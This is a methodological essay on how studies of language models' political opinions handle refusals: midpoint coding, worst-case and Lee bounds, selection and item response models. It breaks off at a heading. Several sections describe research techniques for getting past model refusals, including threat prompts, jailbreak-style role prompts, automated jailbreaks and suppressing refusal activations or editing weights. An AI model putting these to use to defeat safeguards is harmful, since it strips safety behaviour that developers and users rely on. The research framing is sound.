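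An opt-out also misses some replies that express no view. When the team asked Llama 3.3 how concerned it was about AI systems using its personal data, it first chose "extremely concerned". After reflection, it switched to "not at all concerned", with the explanation that it had no personal data or concerns. On the questionnaire's scale, this counts as a swing from one end to the other. Llama's explanation suggests that the question did not apply, and "Refused" would have recorded that better.

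Sturgis and colleagues could ask respondents what they meant by a middle answer. Researchers can ask a model the same question, but the training that shaped its answer also shapes its explanation.

### When a neutral score makes sense

Midpoint coding is most defensible when the researcher wants to know what users see, rather than what position a model would take if it answered. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal and the model fairly describes both sides, the reply has not pushed the user either way, and the developer may have trained the model to do this. Kour and colleagues similarly consider neutral answers and refusals the ideal behaviour on controversial questions in most applications, and they group the two together as "impartial". Dropping the refusals would give a misleading picture of what users see, because it would describe GPT-4 Turbo as extremely pro-choice when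 the model almost never expresses that view to users.

This argument supports scoring a balanced reply as having no *push*, which is different from giving it a *position* of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A reply with no push leaves a user at 8 where they are, while a reply that argues for 5 might move them towards the centre. The non-neutrality index avoids this confusion because a score of 0 means that the reply takes no side. Averaging positions on the scale counts a refusal as an endorsement of the middle.

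The argument also depends on non-answers being balanced, and about a fifth of those that Röttger and colleagues read gave arguments for only one side. Midpoint coding still records these replies as neutral. On questions with a well-established factual answer, even a balanced reply can mislead users by making the evidence look divided.

Even if each reply is neutral, the replies as a set can be unequal across groups. Scoring every refusal as neutral would hide a gap like the one Kashif and colleagues found between prompts about North Koreans and prompts about Americans.

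A neutral reply to a survey question does not guarantee neutral advice. Kour and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated opinions, not recommendations, and that a model's stance on abortion might not carry over into its advice. Likewise, a model that chooses "Refused" on abortion could still steer a user who asks it to recommend a doctor. Testing whether non-answers have a neutral effect would require measuring people's views or choices before and after they read the replies.

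For ambiguous middle answers from people, Raaijmakers and colleagues recommend calculating results twice, once with the answers as neutral and once with them as missing. Researchers can easily run the same check on a model's non-answers. A large difference shows that the result depends on the coding, but a small one doesn't show that either result is right, because the true value may lie outside the range between them. In the 60-item example, the two results are 6.33 and 7.0, while the full mean is 6.0.

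## Pressing a model until it answers

Dropping the declined items and scoring them as neutral both rely on replies the researcher already has. The researcher can also go back and press the model for an answer. Suppose that in the 60-item example a firmer prompt gets an answer to all 20 declined items, and that these answers average 6. The mean over the whole questionnaire is then

(40 × 7 + 20 × 6) / 60 = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67.

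The data now have no gaps, but the result is still too high, because the full mean was 6.0. The error is

share of items pressed × (mean of pressed answers − mean of withheld answers),

here 1/3 × (6 − 4), or 0.67. It disappears only if the model, under pressure, gives on average the answers it had been withholding. Midpoint coding came closer in this example, at 6.33. Pressing would have done better only if the pressed answers had averaged between 3 and 5.

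Researchers press models in at least six ways, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most forceful:

1. *Resampling*: sending the same prompt again until the model answers.
2. *Stricter format instructions*: telling the model to reply with a bare letter or number.
3. *Forced-choice prompts*: adding that the model must pick one of the listed options.
4. *Threats*: adding that something bad will happen if the model does not choose.
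5. *Jailbreak-style role prompts*: asking the model to play a character that its usual rules do not bind.
6. *Altering the model*: suppressing the internal activity behind refusals, so that the model declines far less often whatever the prompt.

### Asking again

*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, resubmitted a prompt up to five times if the first reply was a refusal or contained no readable rating. It excluded a prompt from the analysis of positions only if all six attempts failed. This can recover many answers, since a model that answers an item 30% of the time has an 88% chance of answering at least once in six attempts (1 − 0.7⁶).

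Because reruns use the same prompt, an ordinary user could have received any of the recovered answers. But a model that answers 30% of the time ends up with nearly as complete a record as one that always answers, so *Framing the Narrative* reports refusal rates from the first attempt.

Another part of the same study prompted the model to write up to 50 words on a political issue without directly asking for its opinion. Three other models scored the position of each text, and the study used the median. This reduces refusals without pressure, but it measures the slant of a short text, which may differ from the option the model would pick on a questionnaire.

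### Format instructions and option probabilities

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, stricter format instructions generally produced fewer refusals, but the choice of model mattered at least as much. Five of the six models refused most often under the loosest of the four instructions. The exception, Llama 2 7B, had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%, while the largest Llama 2 model refused less than 10% of the time. These rates include replies in which the model chose a listed option called "Refused".

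Scoring a model by its most probable option letter instead of its written reply avoids refusals, because one letter is always the most probable. Llama 2 7B refused in writing to answer every one of a set of multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, yet Wang and colleagues could still score it from its probabilities. The same can happen in opinion surveys. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues used this method, left "Refused" out of the letters it compared, and reported few refusals. Wang's team found many refusals when they read the replies to questions from the same collection.

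The letters obtained this way can come from the prompt. One of the four instructions included an example answer. When that example ended with "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly over the options. A researcher who looked only at the probabilities would have recorded a strong preference for whichever opinion was listed third.

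### Ten models and four levels of force

Most early studies used forced-choice prompts. In February 2024, Röttger and colleagues searched for articles on language models and the political compass and found 57. Twelve of these had given the Political Compass Test to a model. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. The other two let the model reply freely and used a classifier to sort the replies into "agree" and "disagree". All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five also tested other models.

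The team then measured the effect of such prompts by putting the 62 propositions to its ten models, first without any instruction to choose and then with each of four different instructions. It used a setting that makes replies nearly deterministic. The mildest instruction told the model to answer only with the label of an option, and the next added that it had to pick one of the four. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the last that the user's grandmother would also die. The threats borrow from jailbreaks the idea that a model trained to avoid harm may comply if refusing seems to cause harm.

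| Model | Valid answers without force | Effect of the four instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under all four |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid answers under the mildest |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with the two milder ones, but not with the threats |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Same pattern as Llama 2 13B |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 1.6% | At least 80.6% valid under all four |
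| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0% | At least 80.6% valid, rising with force |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Most valid answers under the mildest |
| GPT-4 (both versions) | 0% | Few or no valid answers under any |

The tenth model, Llama 2 70B, had a compliance rate between those of the two smaller Llama models without forceful instructions, and followed the same pattern as they did with them. More forceful instructions raised compliance in one version of GPT-3.5 and lowered it in Llama 2, but had little effect on GPT-4. A study that uses the same forced-choice prompt for every model will get complete data from some and almost none from others.

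The November version of GPT-3.5 gave one valid answer out of 62 when it was not forced to choose, and 61 when the prompt included the threat about the user's job. All 12 earlier studies had tested GPT-3.5, so much of the early evidence on the politics of language models may describe answers that the model would hardly ever have given without an instruction to choose.

When models were not forced to choose, their non-answers were seldom flat refusals. Of the 100 unforced non-answers that Röttger and colleagues labelled, only 6 were refusals, 95 contained a disclaimer, and 85 argued for one or both sides. Forcing a choice therefore mostly replaced a disclaimer and a discussion of the arguments with a single option.

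### How stable the forced answers are

The team next kept the instruction with the threat about the user's job but tried ten paraphrases of the opening question, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". They tested these on the two models that had answered most reliably. Mistral 7B v0.1 moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis, where negative numbers are left-wing, and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social axis, where negative numbers are libertarian. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis. Each model's overall shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map of the 2020 election.

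Rewording the prompt also switched some individual answers between agreement and disagreement. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Its answers switched in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. The models' overall positions were much more stable, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten paraphrases.

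These models date from 2023, and later ones may behave differently. The closest later test is *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which compared unforced, partly forced and forced prompts. It asked models to rate how offensive a text was, which is a judgement but not a political opinion. Several models refused more often when the prompt did not force them to answer, with highlighted refusal rates ranging from 39.7% for Gemma 2 9B to 74.3% for Llama 2 13B. The effect was weaker when the models rated politeness and almost absent when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, so pressure seems to matter most when a model is already reluctant to answer. Most of these models are also from 2023 and 2024. The more recent Gemma 4 took no position on abortion even when Timoneda's scripted users asked twice more for a direct answer, so GPT-4's lack of response to pressure is not limited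 to older models.

Later work on the Political Compass Test supports the warning about wording. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) again found that the prompt strongly affects results, and noted that researchers were still using the test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) built a different measure from 88,110 responses by 11 models and concluded that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. It also found that measures of political bias often change with the prompt. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) extended the approach of Röttger's team to 14 languages, where translation affects the results in addition to wording.

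### A role prompt as a fallback

Some researchers use answers from a more forceful prompt only when an ordinary one fails. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put questions from American opinion surveys to 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They asked each question ten times with an ordinary prompt, which already told the model to answer with one of the options, and ten times with a jailbreak-style role prompt. If the ordinary prompt produced no valid answer, they used the one from the role prompt, and if both failed, they recorded the answer as missing.

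The appeal of this design is that it disturbs the models as little as possible while filling gaps. Its weakness is that each model's score becomes a mixture of two conditions:

score = (1 − *f*) × mean under the ordinary prompt + *f* × mean under the role prompt,

where *f* is the share of the model's answers that come from the fallback. This share differs between models, because some refuse more than others.

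Suppose two models would both average 6 under the ordinary prompt and 7 under the role prompt, whichever questions they answered. If the role prompt is the fallback for 5% of one model's answers and half of the other's, the models score 6.05 and 6.5. The difference of 0.45 comes entirely from how often each model refused the ordinary prompt. Midpoint coding also turns a difference in refusal into an apparent difference in position, but it is known to pull scores towards the centre, whereas nobody knows in advance which way a role prompt will shift them.

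The bias score that Peng and colleagues use on polarised topics makes the mixture harder to interpret. It takes the share of pro-Democratic answers (*D*) minus the share of pro-Republican ones (*R*), and shrinks the result if the answers are inconsistent:

score = (*D* − *R*) × (1 − *H* / log₂ 3),

where *H*, the entropy, measures how evenly the answers are spread over pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral. Suppose a model gives only pro-Democratic answers under the ordinary prompt and only neutral ones under the role prompt, and that 40% of its answers come from the role prompt. Then *D* − *R* is 0.6, *H* is about 0.97, and the score is about 0.6 × 0.39, or 0.23. The ordinary answers alone would have given 1. The formula penalises the model for inconsistency that the change of prompt produced.

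Peng and colleagues checked whether the role prompt changed the answers. For each model, they averaged the scores by topic under each prompt and calculated the *cosine similarity* between the two sets of averages, which is 1 when one set is an exact multiple of the other. The similarity was above 0.9 for most models, and the team concluded that the role prompt did not meaningfully change what the models said.

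This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of similar size. If a model averaged 2, 4, 3, 2 and 4 on five topics under one prompt and 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3 under the other, every topic would have shifted by at least a point on a five-point scale, but the similarity would still be 0.93. The check also cannot cover the most important cases, where a model never answers a question under the ordinary prompt, because there is no ordinary answer to compare with the fallback.

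The role prompt does not seem to have been very effective either. The average response rate was 66% and did not differ significantly between the two prompts. The fallback could still fill some gaps if the two prompts failed on different questions, but part of that gain may have come from having ten more attempts. Closed commercial models answered much less often than open ones (45% against 76%), so many answers remained missing. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), which also used a jailbreak prompt to obtain opinions, does report fewer refusals with it, and lists its use as a limitation.

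A researcher who uses a fallback should report *f* for each model and show the scores with and without the fallback answers. A cleaner design is to ask every model every question both with and without the role prompt, and to report the two sets of results separately. The researcher can then use the questions answered under both prompts to estimate how much the role prompt changes an answer, though the change could differ on questions that a model declines.

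### Models altered so that they no longer refuse

A researcher who has a model's weights can reduce refusals by changing the model instead of the prompt. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusals in many models depend on a single pattern in the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. Suppressing this pattern makes refusals much rarer. Researchers can do this temporarily, while the model is running, or permanently, by editing the weights. The question stays the same, so this approach avoids the wording changes that complicate other forms of pressure.

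Comparing an altered model with its original is also cleaner than comparing two models with different training. In Hung's study, for example, Llama and the related model Hermes differed mainly in how often they produced usable output.

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) used the temporary method to study prejudice. In each of 4,800 questions, the model is asked which of ten groups (nationalities, religions, body types and so on) is most likely to fit a description. A third of the descriptions are positive ("a promotable employee"), a third negative ("a healthcare scammer") and a third neutral ("a person who takes walks"). For five of the ten models, the table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered validly, meaning that it named exactly one group.

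| Model | Unaltered | Refusals suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |

These percentages use a looser standard than an ordinary response rate, because a question counted as answered if any variant of the method produced a valid answer. Once the models answered, all of them favoured some groups over others. Qwen 14B, for instance, disproportionately chose Muslims for terrorism and overweight people for most of the negative descriptions. The team calls these *silenced biases* and argues that refusals hide them without removing them.

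Some of this unevenness would appear even in a model without prejudice. A model that has to name the nationality most likely to take walks has no sound basis for its answer, and it may well not choose all ten nationalities equally often. The study therefore includes neutral descriptions as a baseline. If a model chooses a nationality more often for negative descriptions than for neutral ones, that is better evidence of prejudice than unequal choices alone.

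Himelstein and colleagues checked in several ways whether suppressing refusals might itself create the preferences. They estimated the refusal pattern from prompts that contained no material about social groups. They also gave the unaltered Llama 2 7B its questions together with either the answer it would prefer once refusals were suppressed or one it would not, and found that its activations separated the two kinds of pair. This suggests that the model already distinguished them before the alteration. It does not show that the distinction is a prejudice, since the preferred answers may name the same few groups repeatedly, and the activations could simply reflect which group was named.

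The team also ran BBQ, an established bias benchmark, on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the alteration. The bias scores hardly changed, but the refusal rate on ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so the alteration had little opportunity to distort the scores. When the team removed the option that let the model decline, the altered model's refusal rate fell to 37% and its answers became more biased.

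Their most useful comparison applies a different kind of pressure, an automated jailbreak. They developed it twice from the same examples, and the two runs produced clearly different patterns of preference. If the jailbreak had been revealing preferences already in the model, the runs should have agreed. The team concludes that the jailbreak created at least some of them. By contrast, different versions of their own method gave similar results. This suggests that random error was small, but the versions were not independent. Each used a random half of the same pool of harmful prompts, so any two versions shared about half their prompts.

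### Two altered models on Taiwan

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested permanently altered versions of two models. One is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the United States, and the other is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from a Chinese developer. Ko put 22 pairs of statements to the original and altered versions of each and asked for a yes or no. In most pairs, one statement fits the position of the Republic of China (ROC), the government in Taiwan, and the other that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Three pairs concern the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and three more are controls about other countries. The score for a pair is

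P(yes to the ROC-side statement) − P(yes to the PRC-side statement),

so a model that says yes to everything scores 0. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and states that the reference side reflects his own position. That affects how to interpret the level of a score more than how to interpret the change between an original and its altered version.

The table gives the results in Traditional Chinese, averaged over the pairs on sovereignty and on 1989.

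| | Bolt, original | Bolt, altered | Qwen, original | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(yes), ROC side | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| P(yes), PRC side | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Score | +0.54 | +0.59 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

Bolt mainly became more likely to answer yes to both of two opposing claims, so asking about only one of them would have been misleading. When asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, the original Bolt answered yes with a probability of 0.42 and the altered version with 0.60. Ko had seen this answer flip in a small pilot and concluded that training had masked a view aligned with the PRC. The full study did not support that conclusion, because the altered model was also more likely to say that Taiwan is a country (0.51, up from 0.22). Bolt is a limited test because the original refused only one of 243 open questions, which left almost no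 refusals to remove.

Removing the refusals raised Qwen's average score by between 0.25 and 0.38, depending on the language and script, mostly because it agreed less often with PRC-side statements in Chinese and more often with ROC-side ones in English. The altered model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of at least 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English.

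The results on 1989 are the most informative, because 23 of Qwen's 27 open-ended responses on that subject were refusals. When Ko required a yes or no, the original Qwen answered, but it was about equally likely to affirm that the army fired on civilians and to affirm the opposite (0.57 and 0.58 in Traditional Chinese). A survey would have recorded this as neutral. The altered version clearly distinguished the two statements, scoring +0.63 for the pair. Forcing a yes or no and altering the model therefore gave different answers on the same subject.

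This is the best evidence in either study that a refusal can hide something, though it comes from three pairs of statements and one model. Ko did not make the altered Qwen. It stores some of its weights more precisely than the heavily compressed original, which could explain part of the change.

### Uncovering a position or creating one

These results could mean that pressure uncovers a position that training has suppressed. Ghafouri and colleagues, one of the teams in the 2024 review, said that their forced-choice prompt gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". This is plausible because training a model to disclaim opinions might change what it writes without erasing what it learned in pre-training. Qwen's answers about 1989 fit this explanation.

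On the opposite reading, pressure creates the position. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers cannot justify conclusions about a model from a side it takes only when forced. A forced choice produces an answer even if nothing in the model favours one option. The answer may then depend on the wording, the order of the options or a general tendency to say yes, much as Llama 2 70B's probabilities followed the letter in the example.

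Answers to role prompts are also hard to interpret because a model can express many positions. *POW* (2025) compares the position a model takes without a role to the full range it can express. Gemini 2.0 Flash was left-leaning and liberal by default, but its range covered 67% of the political space the study mapped. When such a model answers in character, the answer shows only that the position is within its range, not that the model takes it by default.

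Both readings can be right about the same model. GPT-3.5 stayed left-libertarian under every paraphrase but contradicted itself on more than a third of the propositions. Forcing it to answer may have revealed a general lean while creating many of the individual answers. If so, an average over many items could be informative even though individual forced answers are not very reliable.

### Evidence that could separate the two

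If a suppressed position exists, different kinds of pressure should reveal the same one. Suppose a researcher takes 20 items that a model declined to answer and gets an "agree" or "disagree" on each in three ways: with a forced-choice prompt, with a role prompt and by altering the model. If the answers were random, all three would match on about five of the 20 items (2 × ½³ = ¼). Matching on 18 would be strong evidence that the answers are not random.

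Matching answers on all 20 would not yet be evidence of a position, because a model that says yes to everything would also match. The researcher therefore also needs to reverse the items, asking both whether the rich pay too much tax and whether they pay too little. A model with a position should answer the two differently. The 2024 review describes a similar study by Hartmann and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 looked much closer to the centre on a negated version of the Political Compass Test than on the original. Ko's paired statements serve the same purpose.

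Different ways of pressing a model to answer need to have different side effects. Two forced-choice prompts that both demand a label may agree because they share a format. Agreement between a forced choice and a freely written text is more convincing. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this idea in *Whose Side Are You On?*, using 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answers five multiple-choice prompts and writes a reply and a comment. The multiple-choice prompts count as a clear signal only if at least four agree and none gives the opposing answer. The researchers discard the case if support and opposition both appear across the multiple-choice result, the reply and the comment, or if no two of these match.

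The prompts let the model choose "neutral" or "not sure", so they test consistency more than pressure, but the rule would work equally well for pressed answers. It does bring back the problem of missing data, because it keeps only the items on which the model is most consistent, and these may not be typical.

Repeated sampling can also show whether pressure changes a model's answers. When a model answers an item on only some attempts, a researcher can compare the answers it gives freely with those it gives under pressure. If the two match, the pressure probably has little effect on those items. If the free answers average 4 and the pressed answers average 6, the pressure is shifting them. This comparison could have warned the researcher in the 60-item example if the model had answered even a few of the contested items without pressure. For items that a model never answers freely, the researcher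 has to assume that pressure has the same effect.

Neither test matters much if the researcher only wants to know what the model does when it has to choose. Some software accepts only a label, for example when a model sorts comments into "allowed" and "not allowed". A forced-choice prompt resembles those conditions, so the answers it produces are the right ones to measure, as long as the researcher reports the prompt and does not present the results as the model's opinions in general.

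## Estimating willingness to answer and position separately

Forcing a model to answer requires changing the prompt. Researchers who want to keep the original prompt can leave the non-answers as they are and report willingness to answer and position separately. In the 60-item example, the model answered 67% of the items, and its answers averaged 7.0.

Reporting the share of questions answered separately from the average position prevents some of the confusion that a single average causes. Timoneda points out that three different systems could all average 5 on a 0-to-10 abortion scale when refusals count as 5. One refuses every question, the second gives everyone the same balanced opinion, and the third gives pro-choice answers to liberal users and pro-life answers to conservative ones. The share answered identifies the system that refuses everything. To tell the other two apart, researchers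 also have to report the average position for each group of users.

The two numbers do not give the average over the whole questionnaire. If *a* is the share answered, *m* the mean of the answers and *u* the mean of the missing answers, then

full mean = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

The researcher knows every term on the right-hand side except *u*. A researcher who drops the non-answers is in effect assuming that *u* equals *m*, and one who codes them at the midpoint is assuming that *u* is the middle of the scale.

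### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious researcher can let *u* take any value the scale allows. If all 20 missing answers in the example were 0, the full mean would be (40 × 7 + 20 × 0) / 60, or about 4.67. If all were 10, it would be (40 × 7 + 20 × 10) / 60 = 8.0. These are the *worst-case bounds*, and the true mean of 6.0 must lie between them.

The distance between the bounds is the share of missing answers times the length of the scale, here 1/3 × 10, or 3.33 points. Asking the same questions again does not narrow it if the model keeps declining. Midpoint coding gives 6.33 in this example, which is halfway between the bounds of 4.67 and 8.0, but it does not show how far apart they are.

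A researcher can answer some simple questions even with wide bounds. For example, the model's full mean is above 5 if the missing answers would have averaged more than 1, and the researcher can argue about whether that is plausible. A milder assumption also narrows the range. If the missing answers would have averaged within three points of the given ones, *u* lies between 4 and 10, and the full mean lies between 6.0 and 8.0.

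Comparing two models is harder because missing answers from both add uncertainty. If each model answers 80% of the items on a scale from 0 to 10, the averages of their answered items have to differ by more than 2.5 points before worst-case bounds can establish which model has the higher mean across all items.

*Framing the Narrative* calculated such a range for the effect of a user's stated ideology on a model's position. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the range ran from −0.045 to 1.146. The effect would be negative only under an extreme arrangement of the missing responses, but the bounds do not rule that out. The study also ran a *matched analysis*, which uses only cases where a model gave a scorable response under every user description being compared. This keeps the comparison fair but does not show what the model would have said in the excluded cases.

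### Lee's narrower bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, the economist David Lee (2008) developed a way to narrow the bounds on a difference between two groups. He applied it to Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A random draw decided who could enrol, but researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Worst-case bounds put the programme's effect on wages four years after the draw between −75% and 80%. Lee's method narrowed the range to between −3.7% and 11.2%.

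In a hypothetical example, a researcher randomly assigns 100 users of a language model to present themselves as liberal and 100 as conservative. The model gives a position to 40 of the liberals and 30 of the conservatives. Lee's method assumes that every user who gets an answer as a conservative would also have got one as a liberal. Under this assumption, about 30 of the 40 liberals who got an answer would also have got one as conservatives, and the other ten would not.

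The researcher cannot tell which ten those are, so tries both extremes. Suppose the liberal answers are ten 5s, twenty 7s and ten 9s, and the conservative answers average 4. Removing the ten highest liberal answers leaves a mean of 6.33, and removing the ten lowest leaves a mean of 7.67. The groups then differ by 2.33 to 3.67. Worst-case bounds on the same data run from −5.4 to 7.6.

The narrower range covers only users whom the model would answer under either identity, at most 30% of users here.

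Lee's method also depends on the assumption, called *monotonicity*, that a change of identity can add answers or remove them, but not both. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) states this as a requirement that all subjects respond in the same direction. The two answer rates cannot confirm the assumption, because rates of 40% and 30% could arise if the liberal identity adds ten answers per 100, or if it adds 25 and removes 15. Even a small violation can make the method's range miss the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs a case in which the true effect is zero but the method gives a range from 0.02 to 1.46.

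When the two groups answer at the same rate, there is nothing to trim and the bounds shrink to a single number, so the bounds can be narrow even when many answers are missing. In the Job Corps data, the bounds 90 weeks after random assignment were 4.2% and 4.3%, although wages were missing for about 54% of people.

### Selection models

A *selection model* goes further and estimates a single value for the full mean. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s. It has one equation for whether an answer appears and another for what the answer is. For item *i*, the model answers if

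*w*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ > 0,

and its position, whether or not it states one, is

*y*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *w*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ are the parts that the researcher can predict from recorded information, such as the topic and the prompt, while *v*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are the unpredictable parts. The standard version assumes that *v*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ follow a joint normal distribution, with the variance of *v*ᵢ set to 1. If their covariance is *c*, the average position among answered items is

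*m*ᵢ + *c* × λ(*w*ᵢ), where λ(*w*) = φ(*w*) / Φ(*w*).

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The term λ measures how selective the answers are. It is about 0.80 when the model answers half the time and about 0.20 when it answers 90% of the time. If *c* is zero, the missing answers cause no bias.

To estimate *c*, the researcher needs something that changes willingness to answer without changing position. Economists call this requirement an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose one prompt gets answers 50% of the time, with a mean of 7.6, and another gets them 90% of the time, with a mean of 6.4. If the prompts affect only willingness, the 1.2-point drop comes from the change of 0.60 in λ, so *c* is about 2. The full mean is then 7.6 − 2 × 0.80 = 6.0. But if the second prompt also changes the model's position, the researcher cannot tell how much of the drop comes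 from each cause, and 6.0 may be wrong.

Lee developed his bounds because every variable in his Job Corps data that predicted employment could also have affected wages directly.

A variable that affects willingness to answer but not position is at least as hard to find for a language model as for a human respondent. Firmer instructions raise willingness, but they may also change the position, since Röttger and colleagues found that even a paraphrase can switch a model's answer from agreement to disagreement. The user's apparent politics can change both. An external safety filter comes closest, because it can block an answer without affecting what the model wrote. But a researcher who can switch the filter off can read the blocked answers instead of estimating them, and the filter provides no information about refusals that come from training.

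Without such a variable, the software still produces an estimate, because λ is a curve and the equation for position is usually a straight line. The estimate then depends on the assumed normal distribution, which the researcher cannot check for the missing answers.

### A two-stage item response model

Wachter and colleagues used a different pair of equations from *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that test designers use to jointly estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty. Instead of ability, they estimated a language model's tendency to avoid answering and, in a separate stage, its political position.

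The first stage uses the *two-parameter logistic model*. The probability that model *j* declines item *i* is

P(decline) = exp(αᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

- θⱼ is the model's general tendency to decline.
- βᵢ is the item's threshold, the value of θ at which a model declines it half the time.
- αᵢ is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates models that tend to decline from models that don't.

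For an item with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a model with θ = 2 declines about 90% of the time and a model with θ = 0 about 32% of the time. With α = 0.5, the same two models decline about 68% and 44% of the time, so the item is much less useful for distinguishing them.

The second stage uses only the replies that took a position. It applies the *generalised partial credit model*, which is designed for ordered options. Number the options from 0 to 3, so that a higher number always means a more right-wing answer. For each neighbouring pair of options, the probability of choosing the higher one is

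P(*k*, given *k* − 1 or *k*) = exp(*a*ᵢ(*t*ⱼ − *b*ᵢₖ)) / (1 + exp(*a*ᵢ(*t*ⱼ − *b*ᵢₖ))), for *k* = 1, 2, 3.

Here *t*ⱼ is the model's left–right position, *a*ᵢ is the item's discrimination, and the threshold *b*ᵢₖ is the position at which options *k* − 1 and *k* are equally likely. The three thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so moving from "disagree" to "agree" can take a bigger change in position than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". If *a* = 1 and the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, a model at *t* = 1 chooses options 0 to 3 with probabilities of about 1%, 21%, 57% and 21%.

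The formulas above are the standard ones. The paper prints both equations with a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. It also conditions the second equation on reaching at least the lower option, whereas the generalised partial credit model compares neighbouring options. The team fitted its models with existing statistical software, so the errors may affect only the printed equations.

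### What six models did with 105 statements

Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements on American economic and social politics, such as "Abortion should be illegal", and had eight experts and peers review them. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. They also trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each to show what ideological answers look like on this questionnaire. Each of the six models generated 105 free-text responses to every statement.

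| Model | Replies that avoided taking a side |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% |
| GPT-3.5, trained left | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, trained right | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained left | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained right | 12.56% |

In the second stage, the untuned models fell between the versions trained to lean left and those trained to lean right. The team concludes that untuned models mostly avoid taking sides and are less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

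The table supports the statement about avoidance well, but its support for the statement about bias is weaker because the second stage discards the avoided replies and estimates position from the rest. For GPT-3.5, only about 820 of 11,025 replies remain. The two stages are also separate, so the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a model declines because of the position it would have taken. In effect, the second stage differs from a simple average of the remaining replies only in weighting the items more carefully.

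In the 60-item example, such a model would estimate a position from the 40 uncontested items and predict similar answers to the other 20, so it would miss the drop from 7 to 4. A joint model could allow for a correlation between avoidance and position across language models, but estimating that correlation would take many more than six language models, and the declined items would still have to follow the same pattern as the answered ones.

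The dataset is also effectively smaller than it looks. Test designers recommend several times as many respondents as items, and the team met this standard by counting 630 replies to each statement. But those replies come from only six models, and 105 replies from one model are much more alike than replies from 105 people. The item parameters may mostly reflect the contrast between untuned models and models trained to take sides.

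Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study and note that their scores are relative to the models they trained, so a position "between" the two trained versions depends on how far training moved each one. GPT-3.5 and a model as small as Llama 3.2 1B are also poor guides to current systems. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of questions about abortion.

### Six systems and users with different politics

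Timoneda designed his 7,500 conversations to test whether a system's willingness to answer and its position depend on who is asking. He registered his plan in July 2026, before collecting the main data. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the scripted user revealed a randomly assigned identity by stating views on the topic over seven messages, then asked the question and pressed twice for an answer. The five identities for abortion ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Counting users who revealed no view, there were 25 combinations of topic and identity, and each system had 50 conversations for each.

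The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the replies into those that took a position, those that refused, and those that presented one side as fact. They counted a balanced reply as a position only if the system presented the balance as its own view. For example, "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position near 5, while "I can't take sides, but here are the arguments" counts as a refusal.

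The human check on the judges was limited. Timoneda coded the 700 replies himself, and they came from a pilot on abortion that used an earlier GPT release, not from the main experiment. The judges gave a position score to only 145 of the replies, and on those their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with his. The other 555 were refusals or replies on which the judges disagreed. Timoneda had scored 347 of these at 5 and the other 208 at 6 or 7, slightly to the liberal side. Dropping all 555 or scoring them as 5 would therefore lose the slight lean he saw in more than a third of them.

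### The same refusals under three treatments

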